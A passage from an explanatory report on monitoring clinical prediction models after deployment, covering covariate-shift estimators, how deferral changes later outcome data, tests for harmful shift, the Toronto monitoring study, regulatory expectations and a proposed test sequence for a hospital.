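| 283 | Older, more patients of "other" or unknown ethnicity | Too uncertain to compare |

The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overestimated the model's error at each one, and this bias grew as outcome recording depended more on age. One simpler method did well at hospital 443 and another at hospital 199, but B would not know in advance which one suits it, so the combined estimator is the safer choice. The evidence comes from only one source hospital and 20 repetitions of each setting.

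Ulichney and Coston then used real laboratory results as outcomes, such as raised BNP, a sign of strain on the heart. At hospitals 443 and 199, their estimate of the model's error for BNP was significantly higher than the estimate that ignored covariate shift. This part of the study cannot show which estimate was more accurate, because patients without the test have no recorded outcome.

In further simulations, every estimator became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcomes and whether they were recorded. This could easily happen in a hospital, where a doctor may order a troponin test because a patient looks unwell in a way the record does not capture. All the estimators also became biased when the link between characteristics and outcome changed. The formal certificates described earlier also rely on that link staying the same, so B still needs to check its estimate against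 its own outcomes.

### How deferral changes later data

Once the rule is live, the care clinicians give deferred patients can change their outcomes. Suppose B records the model's predictions for deferred patients without showing them to anyone. The model predicts that 30 of 100 deferred patients will die, and all 30 would die under usual care. Because of the deferral, a senior doctor reviews all 100 patients and saves 10 of the 30. B would then count those 10 predictions as false alarms, although the patients would have died without the review.

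A model retrained on these data may rate such patients as low risk, as the earlier pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. If B then stops deferring them, they lose the extra care that lowered their risk.

Deferral can also determine which patients' outcomes B learns. If clinicians order more tests for deferred patients than for kept ones, B creates its own selective labels problem. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a sepsis model that prompts early treatment can change patients' measurements, the tests clinicians order, and the link between the record and the outcome all at once. It is then hard to tell why the model's performance has changed.

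Diagnostic predictions are easier to check than prognostic ones. An expert can grade a retinal photograph months later, and the correct grade does not depend on what the clinician did after seeing it. But a clinician's actions can affect whether a patient dies within 30 days, so the clearest evidence about a prognostic model comes from running it silently, before anyone sees its predictions or deferrals.

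In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) tracked a model's performance for a year at Amsterdam University Medical Centers without showing physicians its predictions. The model predicted whether blood cultures from emergency patients would be positive. Over 3,035 visits, the AUC averaged 0.78, with monthly values between 0.68 and 0.86. All the monthly values stayed within the limits of a control chart, which marks values that vary more than chance would explain.

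The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below the chart's lower limit, and 328 patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. A density-ratio rule could have deferred many of them, even though overall performance remained stable.

The monthly check could detect only large drops in AUC. With about 34 positive cultures a month, an AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a fall to 0.70 in one month could be due to chance. Outcomes were also available only for patients whose doctors took a culture. That was appropriate for this model, which advises doctors who are already considering a culture, but it would not be enough to check a sepsis alarm for all patients.

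### Testing for harmful covariate shift

Outcomes can take weeks to arrive, so B may also want a warning that needs only patients' characteristics. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed one from PQ learning, the framework that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced. With 20 new patients, their test has four steps:

1. Train a second model to agree with the original on the training data and disagree with it on the new patients. Each disagreement counts only 1/21 as much as one agreement on the training data, so 20 disagreements cannot outweigh a single lost agreement.
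2. Train up to four more models, each to disagree on the new patients that remain.
3. Calculate the share of the 20 patients on whom any of these models disagrees with the original.
4. Repeat the process with 100 samples of 20 held-out patients from A. Raise an alarm if the share for the new patients is above the 95th percentile of these results.

Disagreement is difficult when the new patients resemble A's, because the training data allow few other predictions. The test therefore depends on how well the training data determine the model's predictions, as well as on whether the patients look different. A second version measures how uncertain the models' averaged predictions are.

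The table shows how often each test detected a real shift in 100 random samples, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The heart disease records came from health systems in several countries, and the tissue images from several hospitals.

| Test | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 20 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Tissue images, 10 | Tissue images, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
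| Uncertainty | 45% | 88% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 87% |

The uncertainty version did clearly better with 10 or 20 heart disease patients, but a domain classifier did almost as well with 50. The original models performed worse on the shifted data in both cases, so these results do not show how often the test would flag a harmless shift. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may miss a harmful shift if the original model is too simple. Since the test uses no outcomes, it could not detect the missing heart treatment at B.

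### The Toronto monitoring study

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied monitoring over a longer period, using records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. To detect shifts without outcome data, they compared the model's outputs for newer patients, in 14-day windows, with its outputs for the training population.

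The monitor detected differences between age groups and between patients who arrived from different kinds of institution. It also detected changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests one hospital performed, but it missed a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two others. It found no shift when Subasri and colleagues analyzed the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used 14-day windows. A hospital that checked only yearly averages could therefore miss a brief shift.

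Some of these changes coincided with worse predictions. The AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after BNP and D-dimer testing changed. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way around.

Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. Updating every 120 days with the previous 60 days of data worked best. They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, yet they report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups. The study is better evidence that monitoring can detect shifts than of how much retraining helps. It also used past records, so no clinician had changed the outcomes by acting on the predictions.

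### What regulators expect

Medical device regulators place most of the responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer, according to Rotalinti and colleagues. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the MHRA issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, including monitoring deployed models and managing the risks of retraining. The FDA also promotes predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it will make, how it will validate them, and how it will reverse any that reduce performance.

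These principles apply to medical devices in general, not specifically to density-ratio deferral. But Rotalinti and colleagues warn that changing a model's decision threshold can greatly affect safety, and the same is true of changing τ. If a supplier sells the deferral rule as part of a device, its plan should presumably cover both re-estimating the ratio and changing τ. The supplier needs B's recent records to do either properly, so the supplier and B need to agree on who checks the rule and who may change it.

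Rotalinti and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to classify most AI medical devices as high-risk, with duties for both suppliers and the organizations that use the devices. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also emphasizes monitoring after deployment.

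### A test sequence

B should start with the overlap check described earlier. If the check shows that the rule can keep too few patients, B should look for differences in codes and units before going further. B can then use A's outcomes to estimate the error rate among kept patients and check that the effective sample size is large enough for the estimate to be useful.

B next does a silent run, in which it records the prediction, the density ratio and whether the rule would defer for every patient, but shows none of this to clinicians. Once outcomes are known, B can test the covariate shift assumption by comparing the model's error rates at the two hospitals for patients with the same ratio. If the model is wrong for 4% of 400 patients under 65 at A and 12% of 400 at B, the age mix cannot explain the difference. B should then look for differences in treatment, testing or coding before it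 relies on the rule.

After the rule goes live, B should review outcomes in separate random samples of kept and deferred patients. If the rule defers 13% of patients, a simple random sample of 500 contains only about 67 deferred patients, and an error rate of 20% among them has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Sampling 250 patients from each group reduces that margin to 5 points. B should follow up every sampled patient, including those whose doctors ordered no test, to avoid selective labels. For prognosis, the review measures how well the model and clinicians perform together, while the silent run is a better measure of the model alone.

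Finally, B can use these results to review τ. In the example with mean ages of 60 and 70, raising τ from 5 to 8 would cut deferrals from 13% to 6% of patients but loosen the bound on wrong predictions from 5 × e_P to 8 × e_P. Suppose that, for patients with ratios between 5 and 8, the model appears to be wrong 6% of the time and clinicians 12%. The change would then prevent about 5 mistakes per 1,000 patients. But only about 143 of the 250 deferred patients in the review would have ratios in that range, so the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points. B should therefore collect a second sample before it raises τ.
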